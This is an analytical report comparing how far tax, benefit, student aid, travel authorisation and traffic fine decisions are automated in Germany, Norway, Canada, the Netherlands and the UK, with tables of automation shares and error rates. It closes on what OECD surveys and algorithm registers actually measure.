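All 16 state tax administrations work with the federal government on shared software through a programme called KONSENS. It began under an agreement of January 2007 and has had its own statute since 2019. Berlin has used more than 300 of its software components since joining in 2008.

KONSENS had a budget of 312 million euros in 2024. About 29 per cent of this went to regular development and 26 per cent to maintaining existing software. Another 19 per cent, or 60 million euros, was extra money that the state finance ministers approved in November 2023 to modernise the tax administration. Berlin's contribution grew from 2 million euros in 2008 to 13.6 million in 2024.

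Maintenance costs so much partly because tax law keeps changing. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin lists more than 20 laws since 2016 that gave tax officials more manual work, at least for a time. They include tax relief for energy-saving renovations and a global minimum tax for large companies, which began without any automated procedure. Sometimes the government has to act quickly, to meet a European deadline or stop an abuse, and the software is only ready later. Even a law that affects few taxpayers takes up developers who could have worked on automating more cases. Berlin does not measure how much each law reduces the share of assessments it automates.

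States do not always install the KONSENS software available to them. In September 2025, Berlin had still not installed nine components that were ready for use, because its tax administration lacked staff and had more urgent work. One of them analyses the Autofallquote. Berlin has also postponed a component after it caused unexpected errors in another state, so installing software later can help a state avoid faults that others have already found.

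The risk rules are separate from the software that applies them. Under § 88(5), the state finance ministries settle the details of the risk management system together with the federal finance ministry, so that tax law is applied the same way nationwide. One decision by these ministries can move a type of case from officials to software in every state. Because of the secrecy rule, the public may see only a change in the Autofallquote.

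### What the auditors criticised

The Federal Court of Audit, which examines the federal government's spending, has mainly criticised slow progress on IT. Herweg (2019), a finance adviser to the Left party's parliamentary group, cites the court's complaints about delays in introducing uniform tax software. Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit gives the taxation of business partnerships as an example from the court's work.

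One tax office establishes the partnership's profit and each partner's share of it, which the partners' own tax offices need to assess their income tax. According to the court, staff at the first office had to print out data they already held digitally, and staff at the second had to scan the pages and enter the figures by hand. If an audit later changed the profit, they had to do it all again. The government first considered a fully digital transfer in 2008 and expected the software by 2014, then postponed it to 2020. Until such a transfer works, software can hardly assess these partners without staff.

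The same study says that the risk management system, which the tax administration introduced in 2010, was still having initial problems. This is the campaign group's judgement, not the court's. Neither criticism shows how often the system accepts a return that an official would have corrected. The regular checks under § 88(5) ought to produce that information, which would be a better indicator of the quality of automated assessments than the Autofallquote.

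Later audits catch some errors, mostly in businesses. In 2024, auditors examined 1.7 per cent of German businesses and only 0.7 per cent of the smallest ones. Employees, who account for nearly nine in ten automated cases in Thuringia, mostly fall outside these audits, so the random selection of returns matters more for them.

Officials do not necessarily check the returns they handle carefully either. In 2006 the Court of Audit found that tax offices in six states often set the tax of people with very high incomes simply by following their returns. On-site audits were rare, with an average rate of 15 per cent for 2000 and 2001, and one tax office responsible for 100 such taxpayers carried out none. These offices had not yet introduced the risk management system. Since officials did not closely examine every case they handled even then, the later fall in the number of cases they handle does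 not mean an equal fall in the number examined closely.

### Hesse's pilot

In 2025 the state of Hesse began testing income tax assessment without a tax return, under the slogan "Die Steuer macht jetzt das Amt" (roughly, "the tax office now does your taxes"). *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (Pappelbaum 2025) reports that selected taxpayers in the city of Kassel receive an automatically prepared assessment without first submitting anything. The tax office can do this because it already holds much of the information it needs, especially about employees and pensioners.

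Under the pilot, taxpayers receive a finished assessment instead of filling in a return, so they have to notice if it leaves out expenses the tax office cannot know of, such as tools bought for work. People who don't notice may pay too much. Vereinigte Lohnsteuerhilfe, an association that helps its members with income tax, supports the idea in principle but warns that it could put taxpayers at a disadvantage. Without a return, taxpayers also cannot use the free-text field.

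Bavaria prefers to keep the return but make it much shorter. Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Füracker* (2025), a press release named after the state's finance minister, proposes an app for filing with one click and says it could start across Germany in 2026. Many taxpayers seem to want something similar. heise online's *Survey* reports that 51 per cent of people surveyed in August and September 2025 wanted the tax office to fill in the forms with data it already has, so that they would only have to approve the result.

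Either model could raise the Autofallquote considerably, because returns would contain mostly data the tax office already has and fewer claims for an official to check. Hesse's model could also increase the total number of cases. Many employees in Germany do not have to file a return, and if the tax office sent them assessments anyway, it would add many simple cases that software can finish alone. The automated share would then rise even if officials handled as many returns as before.

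## How many benefit and student aid decisions are automated?

Norway's student loan fund handled 88 per cent of its cases in 2025 without an official. Canada reports that about 71 per cent of its unemployment insurance claims are automated, but this includes claims that officials partly handled. For 2011–12, the published Canadian figure was about 60 per cent, but an estimate suggests that the software completed only about 20 per cent of claims alone.

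### Two million cases at Norway's student loan fund

Lånekassen, Norway's student aid fund, pays loans and grants to students and later collects the loan repayments. In 2025 it had about 1.2 million customers and handled more than two million cases for the first time, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). Officials dealt with 253,000 of these cases, and software handled the rest from start to finish.

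| Year | All cases | Cases handled by officials | Published automated share | Share calculated from the case numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.90 million | 255,000 | 87% | 86.6% |
| 2022 | 1.96 million | 259,000 | 87% | 86.8% |
| 2023 | 1.97 million | 250,000 | 87% | 87.3% |
| 2024 | 1.96 million | 249,000 | 87% | 87.3% |
| 2025 | 2.04 million | 253,000 | 88% | 87.6% |

The calculated share rose slowly throughout. The published share is flat for four years and then jumps by a point, mostly because of rounding. Officials handled almost the same number of cases in 2025 as in 2021, while the total grew by about 140,000, so all of the growth was in cases handled by software.

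The share also rose from 86 to 87 per cent early in the pandemic. Borrowers could postpone extra payments at the time, and software handled nearly all of these requests. Fewer borrowers asked the fund to cancel interest, which takes officials more work. The share can therefore rise because people apply for different things, even if the software has not improved.

The small rise in 2025 had more to do with changes to the software. The fund had automated around 72 per cent of student support applications in recent years, and the share rose to 73.8 per cent after the fund introduced a new online form and a data link to the government's integration directorate.

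### Which cases make up the 88 per cent

The total covers every type of case in the fund's case system, and the types differ a great deal:

| Type of case | Automated share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Converting loans to grants after exams, currency adjustments, closing repaid loans | 100% |
| Postponing a loan payment | Over 95% |
| Applying for student support | 73.8% |
| Cancelling interest | Roughly 63% (estimate) |

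The last figure is an estimate from processing times. Applications to cancel interest took a little over 29 days on average, and those that officials handled took 79 days. If the automated ones took almost no time, officials handled about 37 per cent of all these applications. The same method gives 28 per cent for student support applications, where the actual figure was 26 per cent, so it seems to work reasonably well.

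Borrowers can wait much longer for some types of decision than for others. In 2024, most people who asked to postpone a payment got an answer the same day, while some who asked the fund to cancel interest that autumn waited up to seven months, according to Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2024* (2025). The long waits are partly because officials deal with student support first, so that students have money when term starts.

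The cases that never need an official raise the overall automated share considerably. The fund's second set of figures, on processing times, leaves out these cases and adds written enquiries from customers. In that set, officials handled 494,000 of the 1.41 million cases and enquiries in 2025, or 35 per cent. Software handled the other 65 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the main figures for the same year.

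The 65 per cent figure is too low as an automated share because it counts enquiries, which are not decisions. If officials answered all the enquiries, and if the second count includes nearly all the cases that officials handled, software handled about 78 per cent of the actual cases in that count. By the same rough calculation, around 870,000 of the fund's two million cases belong to types that software always or almost always handles alone.

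Many of these cases are small steps that follow from an earlier decision, such as recalculating a loan when the exchange rate changes. The fund also counts individual decisions separately. There were 1.71 million, fewer than the number of cases, and software made 87 per cent of them. Counting decisions instead of cases makes little difference to the automated share here, but it might in an agency with a different mix of work.

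No official takes part while the software handles a case that the fund counts as automated. But some enquiries contain new information about an application, and the fund separately counts the work of reading them.

### Canada's "partially or fully automated" claims

Employment Insurance is Canada's federal insurance for people who lose their jobs or take sickness, maternity or parental leave. Service Canada, part of Employment and Social Development Canada, handles the claims. Nearly all claimants apply online, and their employers send in a record of employment, which shows how long the claimant worked, what they earned and why they stopped. Software uses these records to check whether the claimant qualifies and to calculate how much to pay and for how long.

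If the software cannot finish a claim, another system divides the remaining work into tasks and sends them to officials. One official might find out why the claimant left a job while the software calculates the benefit. A partly automated claim like this counts towards the published figure in the same way as a claim that no official saw.

The table combines two editions of the official statistics, the Government of Canada's *Annex 4* for 2023–24, which goes back to 2019–20, and the Government of Canada's *Annex 4* for 2024–25:

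| Financial year | Claims handled | Partially or fully automated | Payment or refusal notice within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3.33 million | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| 2020–21 | 7.96 million | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| 2021–22 | 3.39 million | 77.4% | 85.4% |
| 2022–23 | 2.98 million | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| 2023–24 | 3.13 million | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| 2024–25 | 3.20 million | 70.8% | 87.4% |

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of Employment Insurance (EI) Automation and Modernization* (2016) gives earlier figures of 59.7 per cent for 2011–12 and nearly 66 per cent for 2012–13. The government once planned to raise the share of claims automated from 44 to 70 per cent within three years, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Goal to have 70 per cent of claims automated over 3 years*. The latest figure is just above that target and below the pre-pandemic figure.

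The evaluation also cites a separate study, which estimated that the software completed about 20 per cent of claims by itself in 2011–12. For the other 80 per cent, it did as many of the tasks as it could and left the rest to officials. If both studies counted the same claims, about a third of the claims in the published figure were fully automated.

The annual statistics give only the combined figure, which was 70.8 per cent in 2024–25, so the fully automated share cannot be higher than that. If it were still a third of the combined figure, it would be about 24 per cent, or some 760,000 claims. It may well be higher, because the department has added software since the one-third figure that removes some common reasons for involving an official.

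Officials may also return to a claim after the software has finished processing it, because Service Canada often receives new information about claims it has already decided. They then check whether anything needs to change, which the department describes as complex work that is hard to automate.

On the other hand, the Canadian figure leaves out many simple steps of the kind Norway's fund includes. Claimants must report every two weeks whether they have worked or earned anything, to confirm that they are still eligible. Most of these reports presumably involve no official. If Canada counted each report as a case, its automated share would probably be much higher.

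The figure also varies by region, although every region uses the same software and follows the same federal law. In 2024–25 it was 77.8 per cent in the Atlantic provinces and 69.2 per cent in the west. Differences in the kinds of employers may be part of the reason. Seasonal industries such as fishing and farming are much better than others at sending in employment records on time, and a missing record can stop the software from finishing a claim.

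### How the pandemic changed the Canadian figure

The highest Canadian figure, 88.9 per cent, comes from the first year of the pandemic, when the number of claims more than doubled. *Chapter 4* of the Government of Canada's 2024–25 report on the programme explains that temporarily simplified rules had made claims easier to automate. When those rules ended, the automated share fell to 70.8 per cent within two years, and a smaller share of claimants heard back within 28 days. The change in rules seems to be the main reason for the fall in automation, since the department has not described any comparable loss of software.

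Simpler rules can leave the department with more checking to do later. During the pandemic, it paid an emergency benefit based on what applicants said about themselves. Over the next four years, officials checked more than 164,000 of these cases and identified about 457 million dollars in savings. They looked for cases with a higher risk of error or fraud, so the result does not show how many payments were wrong overall.

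Waiting times improved again after 2022–23 while the automated share stayed flat. The department had hired and trained more staff, increasing the number of officials working on claims from 3,168 in March 2021 to 4,320 two years later.

Something similar happened after the financial crisis. The department had taken on about 800 temporary staff to deal with extra claims, and when they left, the number of people waiting more than 50 days rose from 36,455 in 2010–11 to 99,552 in 2011–12. By then the software was helping with more than half of all claims, but the claims that waited longest were mostly complex ones that it could not finish.

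### Where Canada uses AI

Most of this automation follows fixed rules. Since June 2020, Service Canada has also used an AI model to read comments that employers add to employment records. Comments normally stop the automatic process, but the model can handle some of them so that no official has to read them.

Employers sent in about 920,000 records with comments in 2024–25, and the model processed 51.3 per cent of them. The department says the model is 99.6 per cent accurate. If that rate applies to every record the model processed, it got roughly 1,900 wrong that year. The share it can process has ranged from 33.7 per cent in 2022–23 to 51.3 per cent in 2024–25.

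Canada's model has a larger role than the one the Swedish Tax Agency used in 2019, which also sorted free-text comments but always passed them to an official. The Canadian model can affect whether an official takes part in a claim, but fixed rules still determine whether the claimant qualifies and how much they receive.

The department has also developed a machine learning model for claims that need recalculating, according to the Government of Canada's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog*. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees built from past data. It predicts the most likely result of each recalculation so that the department can separate out those unlikely to affect the claimant.

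A simpler tool processes benefit reports for Canada's Work-Sharing programme, under which employees work fewer hours to avoid layoffs and receive benefits for part of the lost pay. Officials processed all the reports by hand until autumn 2020, when the department introduced software that carries out the routine on-screen steps a person would otherwise do. According to the Government of Canada's *Chapter 4* (2020–21 edition), 73 per cent of the reports had since gone through without any human involvement.

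This 73 per cent looks similar to the 70.8 per cent for ordinary claims, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What counts as automated | What it is a share of | Official involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, all student loan fund cases: 88% (2025) | Software handled the whole case | All incoming cases, without enquiries | No |
| Norway, student support: 73.8% (2025) | Software handled the whole application | Applications for student support | No |
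| Canada, insurance claims: 70.8% (2024–25) | Software handled at least part of the claim | Employment Insurance claims | Often |
| Canada, Work-Sharing: 73% (2020–21) | Software handled the whole report | Reports for benefits under an existing arrangement | No |

The Norwegian figure for student support is the closest match to what most people would call a benefit claim, because it covers applications for money in which the agency has to check whether the applicant qualifies. It is higher than the 56 per cent for Swedish parental benefit in 2019.

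### Awards and refusals

None of these figures separates awards from refusals. The Norwegian fund and Canada both count whether an official took part, whatever the result. Canada also combines payments and refusals when it measures how quickly claimants hear back. An automated share of 88 per cent could come from a system that only approves simple applications, as Swedish parental benefit does, or from one that also refuses applications.

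The difference matters because an automatic refusal or demand for money can harm the person directly. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent such demands to many benefit recipients. A mistaken award mostly costs the state money, though it can also harm the recipient if the state later asks for the money back.

The two kinds of mistake are also discovered in different ways. People who disagree with a Canadian decision can ask for another official to reconsider it, and the department received about 70,000 such requests in 2024–25. It changed or reversed 47.9 per cent of the decisions it reconsidered. People had chosen to challenge these decisions, so the error rate for all decisions is certainly much lower.

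Many of the requests concern questions that software would struggle to answer. The most common is whether the claimant had a good reason to leave a job (22 per cent), followed by whether they were available for work (13 per cent). If officials make most of the refusals and software mostly approves claims, officials will seem to make far more mistakes than software in any count based on complaints.

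### Do automated decisions contain fewer errors?

Canada has published the most direct comparison of accuracy with and without manual work. According to Employment and Social Development Canada, reviewers checked whether staff and software had followed national policies and procedures. For claims that software handled from start to finish, the accuracy rate was 96.5 per cent in 2007–08 and 100.0 per cent in 2011–12. When the reviewers included manual work, the rate was 84.0 per cent in 2007–08 and 85.9 per cent in 2011–12.

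This does not show that software would do better than officials on the same claims. The department had mainly automated simple claims, such as those with one employer and complete information, so officials got the harder ones. The test also favours software, because a program written to follow a procedure will nearly always follow it. The evaluation notes that officials can depart from the procedure and still pay the right amount.

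What claimants and taxpayers care about more is whether the payments are correct. The department estimates this by drawing a random sample of claims each year and checking them in detail, including with the employers. It reviewed 504 in 2024–25 and estimated that 93.3 per cent of the money had gone out correctly, below its target of 95 per cent. It divided the errors by who had made them:

| Source of the error | Share of all benefits paid | Estimated amount |
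|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 3.8% | 915 million dollars |
| Department staff | 2.3% | 547 million dollars |
| Employers | 0.6% | 134 million dollars |

The department does not divide these errors into automated and manual claims. Most of the claimants' errors happened while they were receiving the benefit, usually because they misreported their earnings or did not mention turning down a job. Automating more first decisions would not prevent these errors, which are the largest group.

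Errors by staff rose from 0.8 per cent of benefits in 2020–21 to 2.3 per cent in 2024–25, while the automated share fell. Other factors could explain the rise, so it does not show that officials make more mistakes than software. The department changed how it draws the sample during this period, and in March 2023 half of its officials had been doing the work for a year or less. The simpler pandemic rules also gave staff fewer chances to make mistakes.

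The Norwegian fund's assessment of its own decisions is even less useful for a comparison. Lånekassen identified a risk of poor quality in 13,057 decisions on student support, 7.8 per cent of those that officials made, and in 1,284 decisions on repayment. It attributes the risk to complicated rules, unclear documents and cases with many steps.

The fund gives no such figure for automated decisions and counts them all as correct. Its figures for officials are estimates of possible errors, not counts of errors found. So they cannot show that the software makes fewer errors, only that the fund worries more about complex manual cases.

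The fund checks some of the information its decisions depend on. Students who live away from their parents can have part of their loan turned into a grant, and the fund mostly takes their word for where they live. In 2025 it checked about 25,000 students who had said they lived away from home the year before. It first removed those who seemed unlikely to be living with their parents, then drew a random sample from the rest and asked for proof.

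About 96 per cent of those checked sent enough documents, and about 3 per cent lost the right to the grant, mainly because they sent none. The fund turned about 50 million kroner back into ordinary loans. It had recovered more between 2017 and 2019, when it used machine learning as well as random selection to choose whom to check, though it says there may be other reasons for the difference.

The check shows how often students could not support what they had told the fund, but not whether software or officials had approved their claims. A fair comparison would need similar claims in both groups. An agency could, for instance, give officials some of the claims that software can finish, then see how often the results differ and which were right. German tax offices already have to send some returns to officials at random, so a test of this kind would be fairly easy there.

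### What makes a benefit easy to automate

The most important condition for automating a decision is that the agency can get the facts without anyone having to interpret a document. The Norwegian fund collects data from the tax administration, the labour and welfare agency, schools and universities. When it gained access to better unemployment data, the automated share of interest cancellation decisions rose by about 1.5 percentage points in 2025, which required no change to the rules for cancelling interest.

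Canada depends more on employers, who issue nearly 12 million employment records a year. About 98 per cent now arrive electronically, but many arrive late. Officials have to step in about 68,500 times a year because a record the software needs is late or missing.

The number and type of conditions also affect how easily a decision can be automated. Software can easily check whether a student has passed an exam, because the university either has a result or does not. Establishing whether someone had a good reason to quit a job is much harder, because the employer and the employee may disagree. Norwegian officials also spend a lot of time on applications for sickness grants and debt cancellation.

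Vague conditions can cause problems even where the law gives officials little discretion. Norway's student aid fund says the criteria for its extra grant for students with disabilities are not very precise. The number of recipients has grown almost fivefold in ten years. The rule that recipients may not have wage income while they receive the grant is precise, so the fund has introduced regular income checks, although it is harder to determine from data who counts as disabled.

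Since the start of 2026, Norwegian borrowers in some rural municipalities have been able to apply for partial cancellation of their student debt. Norway's student loan fund built software that checks whether they qualify using the national registers of residents, employees and businesses. The fund expects to automate many of these applications but does not yet know how many. The share of all its decisions that are automated may fall slightly in 2026, because any large new scheme with a rate below 88 per cent lowers the average.

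Preparing the software in advance can also be wasteful. For just over three years, the fund used about half of its development capacity on a new loan for adults who want further education. The system was ready in early 2025, but later that year the government decided not to introduce the loan for now, and the fund has to remove the parts it no longer needs.

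## How far are permits, visas, registrations and fines decided automatically?

Software issues most British travel authorisations and probably most Dutch traffic fines without an official's involvement. The UK granted 23.2 million travel authorisations in the year to June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people come to the UK each year?* (2026), and the Netherlands issues over seven million traffic fines a year. But officials make every refusal in the British scheme and in Canada's immigration system. Swedish parental benefit and learner's permits work in much the same way. With traffic fines, however, software can penalise someone who never applied for anything.

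### Traffic fines in the Netherlands

For about 35 years, a Dutch law known as the Wahv has treated minor traffic offences as an administrative matter, outside the criminal courts. The law was originally meant to deal with these offences quickly while giving people a reasonable chance to challenge a fine, according to WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. The Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB) sends out and collects the fines.

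A speeding fine from a camera works roughly like this:

1. A camera measures the car's speed and photographs its number plate. On some motorways, cameras record when a car enters and leaves a stretch of road, and software works out its average speed.
2. The vehicle register shows who the registered keeper is.
3. The size of the fine follows from a fixed tariff.
4. The agency sends the fine to the keeper, who generally has to pay even if someone else was driving.
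5. A keeper who disagrees can appeal to the public prosecutor and then to a court. This may be the first time that an official considers the circumstances.

The fourth step makes the fine much easier to automate, because the Wahv doesn't require establishing who was driving, which is hard to do with a camera. DSP-groep's *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*, the first full evaluation of the law, nevertheless found that imposing and collecting the fines is more complicated than it looks.

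The agency's figures for 2025 are in CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026):

| Offence | Fines in 2025 | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 5,494,764 | 72.6% |
| Traffic lights | 215,539 | 2.8% |
| Parking and stopping | 493,220 | 6.5% |
| Other | 1,367,338 | 18.1% |
| Total | 7,570,861 | 100% |

In 589,281 of these cases the police had stopped the driver. The other 92 per cent of fines relied on the number plate alone. These were not all fully automated, because an officer who finds a badly parked car with nobody in it can also write down the number plate. Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*, a trade magazine article, nevertheless describes all the number-plate fines for early 2026 as automatic camera fines.

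Speeding and traffic-light fines together make up 75 per cent of the total, which is probably a better estimate, though still a rough one. The police stop some speeding drivers themselves, and an official may look at some photographs before the fine goes out. Cameras may also detect some offences in the "other" row, such as holding a phone. The agency does not publish the number of fines that no official saw.

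Cameras on the A2 motorway between Amsterdam and Utrecht led to 157,813 fines in the first four months of 2025, according to Rijksoverheid's *Overtredingen 1e tertiaal 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2025). That is about 1,300 a day and 7 per cent of all Dutch traffic fines in those months.

The automated share therefore depends partly on whether the cameras are working. Speeding fines in the Netherlands fell by 8 per cent in 2025, possibly because the authorities were replacing equipment, while the share of fines that followed a police stop rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per cent. Someone who looked only at the shares might think the country had moved slightly away from automation.

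The average fine also rose by 49 per cent, from €75.57 in 2019 to €112.82 in 2025. CJIB's *Verkeersboetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026) attributes this to policy decisions to raise fines by more than inflation. People who don't pay on time also owe a surcharge, which has grown too because it is a percentage of the fine. CJIB thinks the surcharges are too high, but the percentages are set by statute, so it had to ask for a change in the law.

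Since June 2025 the agency has been able to waive a surcharge if the person could not help paying late or if the effect would be disproportionately harsh. By the end of February 2026 it had received about 760 requests, granted almost 390 and refused about 160, according to a government letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer (2026). People with a good case are more likely to ask, so these figures do not show that most surcharges are too harsh. But 760 requests in nine months is very few for a system that issues about 630,000 fines a month, and some people with a good case probably never asked.

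### The UK's electronic travel authorisation

Visitors who do not need a visa for the UK generally need an electronic travel authorisation (ETA) before they set off. It lets them travel to the border, where an officer can still question them and refuse entry. The Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), the guidance for officials who handle these applications, describes a process that is automated as far as possible:

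1. The traveller submits passport details and a photograph of their face, and answers a few questions about criminal convictions and any involvement in war crimes, terrorism or extremism.
2. Software tries to confirm the traveller's identity. If it cannot, an official checks the application and either accepts or rejects it. Someone whose application is rejected can apply again.
3. Software looks for adverse information about the traveller in government records. If it finds any, or if the traveller has declared something, an official investigates and decides whether to grant or refuse the authorisation.
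4. If neither check has raised a problem, software grants the authorisation.

VisasNews' *UK* (2026), an article on a travel news site, reports 23,177,486 grants, 30,050 refusals and 82,465 rejections in the Home Office's data for the year to June 2026. Officials make all the refusals and rejections, so they took part in at least 112,515 decisions. At most 99.5 per cent of decisions were therefore automated.

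The automated share must be somewhat lower, because officials also grant some of the applications that software passes to them. The Home Office does not publish how many. If officials granted nine for every one they turned down, the automated share would be about 95 per cent.

Under the guidance, officials must not use discretion in these cases. They must refuse anyone who has ever received a prison sentence of 12 months or more, or who was convicted of any offence in the past 12 months. A computer could apply both rules if it had reliable data. Other grounds for refusal are harder to automate, such as whether someone's presence would be "not conducive to the public good". An official may also have to work out whether a foreign conviction was for something that is legal in the UK. Members of a parliamentary committee gave homosexuality as an example when they questioned the responsible minister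 in 2024.

Data protection law gives people the right to have a human review a decision only when it is fully automated. Travellers who received an authorisation from the software therefore have a month to ask for a review, but travellers whom an official refused have no right to one and cannot appeal either.

Refused travellers can apply for a visitor visa instead, which usually takes about three weeks. The chair of the Justice and Home Affairs Committee doubted that this was fair, since applicants may not know what they have to disprove (transcript in *Electronic border management systems*, 2024). In its privacy notice *Electronic travel authorisation*, the Home Office recommends the same visa to people who don't want software to process their application.

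The committee also asked which databases the software checks. Officials said it checks every applicant against British security, crime and immigration data, including information from Interpol, but declined to give a full list. Lord Filkin, a member of the committee, argued that checking 30 million people a year achieves little unless the data can identify the few who are dangerous. The minister replied that the government had not previously checked these travellers against the databases at all. Both could be right, but neither gave figures on how many dangerous travellers the checks find or miss.

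Outsiders cannot easily find out more. In April 2025 the UK's information regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold a detailed technical specification from someone who had asked about the ETA and passenger information systems. It accepted that the Home Office could rely on an exemption for information that would harm immigration controls (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2025). German tax offices keep their risk rules secret for a similar reason.

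Since February 2026, airlines may turn away passengers without a required authorisation. The software never refuses anyone, but a traveller whose case goes to an official may miss a flight while waiting for an answer.

### Canada's travel authorisations and visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) automates more of the work in some programmes than in others. It lists these programmes in *Uses of technology across the department*. IRCC divides a decision into two main questions. *Eligibility* is whether the applicant meets the programme's conditions, and *admissibility* is whether there is a reason to keep them out of the country, such as a criminal record.

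Software can answer both questions and give the final approval for an electronic travel authorisation, Canada's equivalent of the British ETA. Most applicants receive it within minutes, according to IRCC's *Electronic travel authorization (eTA)*, and the others get an email within 72 hours if they need to send documents. Software can also give final approval under a temporary programme for Ukrainians.

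Software can approve a visitor visa applicant's eligibility, but an officer then checks admissibility and makes the decision. The automated share of visitor visas is therefore zero, even though software alone may have assessed whether a routine applicant meets the eligibility conditions.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) does not seem to publish the share of travel authorisations it decides automatically. Just For Canada's *Electronic Travel Authorization (eTA)*, a page on an immigration information site, reports that the department met its standard of automatic approval within five minutes 87 per cent of the time in 2024–25. This figure measures speed, so an automatic approval that took six minutes would miss the standard. It is also unclear whether the 87 per cent includes applications that went to officers.

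IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that software has assessed more than seven million applications. That total covers several programmes and several years, and it may include applications that the software looked at and passed to an officer, so it can't be treated as a count of automated decisions.

#### Rules that come from a learned model

The software for travel authorisations follows "if-then" rules that officers wrote. Officers also wrote some of the rules for visitor visas. The department derived the other if-then rules by using machine learning on data from past applications to identify which kinds were routine. It began with applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the approach to all other countries in January 2022.

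These rules fall between the two categories of software. They are as fixed as any other written rules, but no legislator or official chose all of them, and some may reflect past officers' habits that the law does not require. IRCC says it reviews the rules for bias. A department like this one could answer yes or no to a survey that asks only whether agencies "use AI to make decisions".

#### Can sorting lead to refusals?

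According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, none of the department's systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. This restriction seems to be the department's own policy. Canadian immigration law allows automated systems to make decisions, so the department might be able to introduce automatic refusals without a new statute.

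The sorting could still influence refusals indirectly. An officer who receives an application for full assessment may guess that the software did not classify it as routine and look at it more sceptically. The department trains officers not to draw this conclusion. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* reports that in one programme, for visitors who want to change or extend their stay, officers approve most of the applications the software leaves to them. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether they would have approved more without the sorting.

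New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that University of Toronto researchers compared the department's published impact assessment with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants. Applicants who were refused or who waited for months often could not tell whether software had sorted their case. People with problems are more likely to post, so the study cannot show how common this is or whether the sorting harmed anyone. The department could test whether sorting affects refusals by mixing some routine applications, unmarked, with the others that officers review, and comparing their refusal rate with that of routine applications already marked as eligible.

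### Registrations and instant approvals

Registration, such as that of motor vehicles in Germany, should be easy to automate because the authority often only has to check that a form is complete and matches other records. However, published numbers are rare. The UK's EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay, includes automatic grants, but the total in the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026) includes only an estimate of their number.

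Some Chinese cities advertise instant approval "without human intervention". Shenzhen, for example, introduced it in 2018 for graduates registering as residents of the city, and later extended it to other services. Cities tend to publicise the number of services that offer instant approval rather than the number of decisions made this way, so a rarely used licence counts as much as a registration that a million people need. An official may also still handle an application for an "instant" service if the applicant's data do not match.

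### Why software issues fines but not refusals

The systems with a documented procedure compare as follows:

| System | What software can do alone | What officials do | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch traffic fines | Impose a fine | Stop some drivers, decide appeals | Perhaps about 75% (estimate) |
| UK travel authorisations | Grant | Refuse, reject, grant doubtful cases | Below 99.5% |
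| Canadian travel authorisations | Grant | Refuse, grant doubtful cases | Not published |
| Canadian visitor visas | Approve eligibility | Check admissibility, grant, refuse | 0% |

This may be partly because fines depend on simpler facts than many refusals do. A camera can measure a car's speed, but an official may have to interpret a foreign conviction. That doesn't explain why officials still make refusals under the British rule on 12-month sentences, which is about as mechanical as a speed limit.

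The number of unfavourable decisions probably matters more. British officials make about 310 refusals and rejections a day, which a small team can handle. The Netherlands issues about 19,000 number-plate fines a day. All are unfavourable, so requiring officials to make every unfavourable decision would end the automation of these fines. In a travel scheme that approves over 99 per cent of applicants, the same rule would apply to less than 1 per cent of decisions.

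A mistaken fine is also easier to correct than a mistaken visa refusal. The state can refund €80 to someone who wins an appeal, but it cannot make up for a wedding that a refused traveller missed. This is less true for people who cannot afford the fine and face a growing surcharge while they try to resolve it.

A government could still automate refusals despite these reasons. Lawyers who handle applications for ESTA, the American travel authorisation, describe it as fully automated, including refusals. Britain and Canada may also automate more cautiously than most countries, since governments that publish detailed procedures for automated decisions probably worry more about how those decisions look.

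## What do international surveys and algorithm registers measure?

None of the main international sources counts automated decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, surveys governments and tax administrations to count how many use a given technology. Algorithm registers, the public lists of algorithms that authorities use, count systems. The closest figure to a share of automated decisions comes from a 2024 survey, in which about three quarters of tax administrations reported that software processes income tax returns and sends assessments without human intervention. That figure does not show how many assessments they issue this way.

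### How many governments use AI

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. It covers four areas:

| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 | 31 of 36 |
| Public services | 22 of 33 | 27 of 36 |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 | 13 of 36 |
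| Oversight and accountability | Not asked | 12 of 36 |

Governments supply this information themselves through a questionnaire. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re‑usable Data Index*, they completed it in the first half of 2025, and their answers cover policies and projects from January 2023 to December 2024. The "2025" figures therefore don't cover anything after 2024.

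Germany and the United States did not take part. The OECD's country note for Germany gives only a score for open data, 0.47, which rates how well the government publishes its data and does not measure automated decisions.

The number of countries using AI in public services rose by five between the two surveys, but the second survey added Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland. If all three use AI in public services, the net increase among the original 33 countries was two.

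The survey counts a country whose only AI is a chatbot the same as one where a learned model decides benefit claims. The OECD's example of AI in public services is Askur, a chatbot on Iceland's central government website that deals with 90 per cent of citizens' correspondence. The survey does not show whether any of the 27 countries uses a model for decisions of that kind.

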